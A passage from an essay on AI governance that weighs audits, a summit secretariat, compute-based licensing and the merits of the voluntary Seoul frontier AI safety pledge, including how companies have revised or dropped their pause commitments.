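Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees tend to perform better when they know an audit is coming and may tell an outsider about problems they have hidden from senior managers. Published results would also show competitors whether a rival was keeping its promises. This bears on Anthropic's argument for giving up its pause commitment, because a company that fears others will cut corners has more reason to hold back if it can see that they are not.

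Deeper reviews require more access, which creates security risks. A reviewer might learn how a company protects its model weights or when it plans to release a product, and could leak that information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest separating reviewers' duties, logging which files they open and having them read sensitive documents in a secure room. Reviews also take managers' time and involve fees. Some of the expenses are the same for a small company as for a large one, so smaller signatories may not be able to afford a full review.

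A compliance review tests only whether a company follows its own framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough would require a separate "adequacy" review. Google could therefore pass a compliance review perfectly without ever pausing, because its framework no longer provides for a pause.

A permanent secretariat for the summits would be a simpler check. Each summit has had a different host with its own priorities, and after Seoul nobody had the job of asking the companies what they had done. A small staff could send every signatory the same questions each year, publish the answers and keep a public record of each change to a framework. The secretariat could not force a company to stop, but it would make it harder for a company to drop a promise unnoticed from one version of its framework to the next.

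*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes much further. Developers would notify their government before a large training run and eventually need its approval, much as rocket launches do. Regulators would halt runs that broke the rules, and later use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models. Governments could enforce this by allowing only companies that accept oversight to accumulate enough advanced chips. The idea is plausible because many of the steps in making such chips are each carried out by only one to three companies in the world. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers could train powerful models with far less computing power or across many sites.

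### The case for a voluntary pledge

The Seoul pledge came together much faster than these schemes. The two governments announced it less than seven months after the Bletchley summit. The Commission could not enforce the EU's rules on the most capable models until more than two years after Seoul, and New York's law will take effect later still. Because the field changes so fast, having even a weak pledge in 2024 may have been more useful than a strong law that was still to come.

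The pledge also covers companies in six countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, and no single legislature could have bound them all. A company that already publishes a framework for one government can adapt it for another, which makes later regulation easier everywhere.

Several supporters quoted in the UK government's press release hoped that the pledge would help prepare for legislation. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Ben Garfinkel, director of GovAI, expected it to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, stressed that governments could not see enough of what companies were doing to assess the risks, and welcomed the greater transparency.

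They were largely right about frameworks, which California, New York and the EU have all since written into their rules. It is hard to know how much of this is due to Seoul, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before the summit and lawmakers could have copied those. The promise to stop has had less influence on legislation. Only the EU has given a regulator the power to take a dangerous model off the market, and California and New York both dropped their proposed bans on dangerous releases.

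A voluntary pledge can also make binding rules seem less urgent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic of using its own commitments this way, and OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 listed voluntary commitments to the White House among the reasons to leave regulation to the federal government. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* had also cited the support of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for its light approach. This doesn't prove that lawmakers would have acted sooner without the pledge. But Anthropic itself warned in 2024 that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval.
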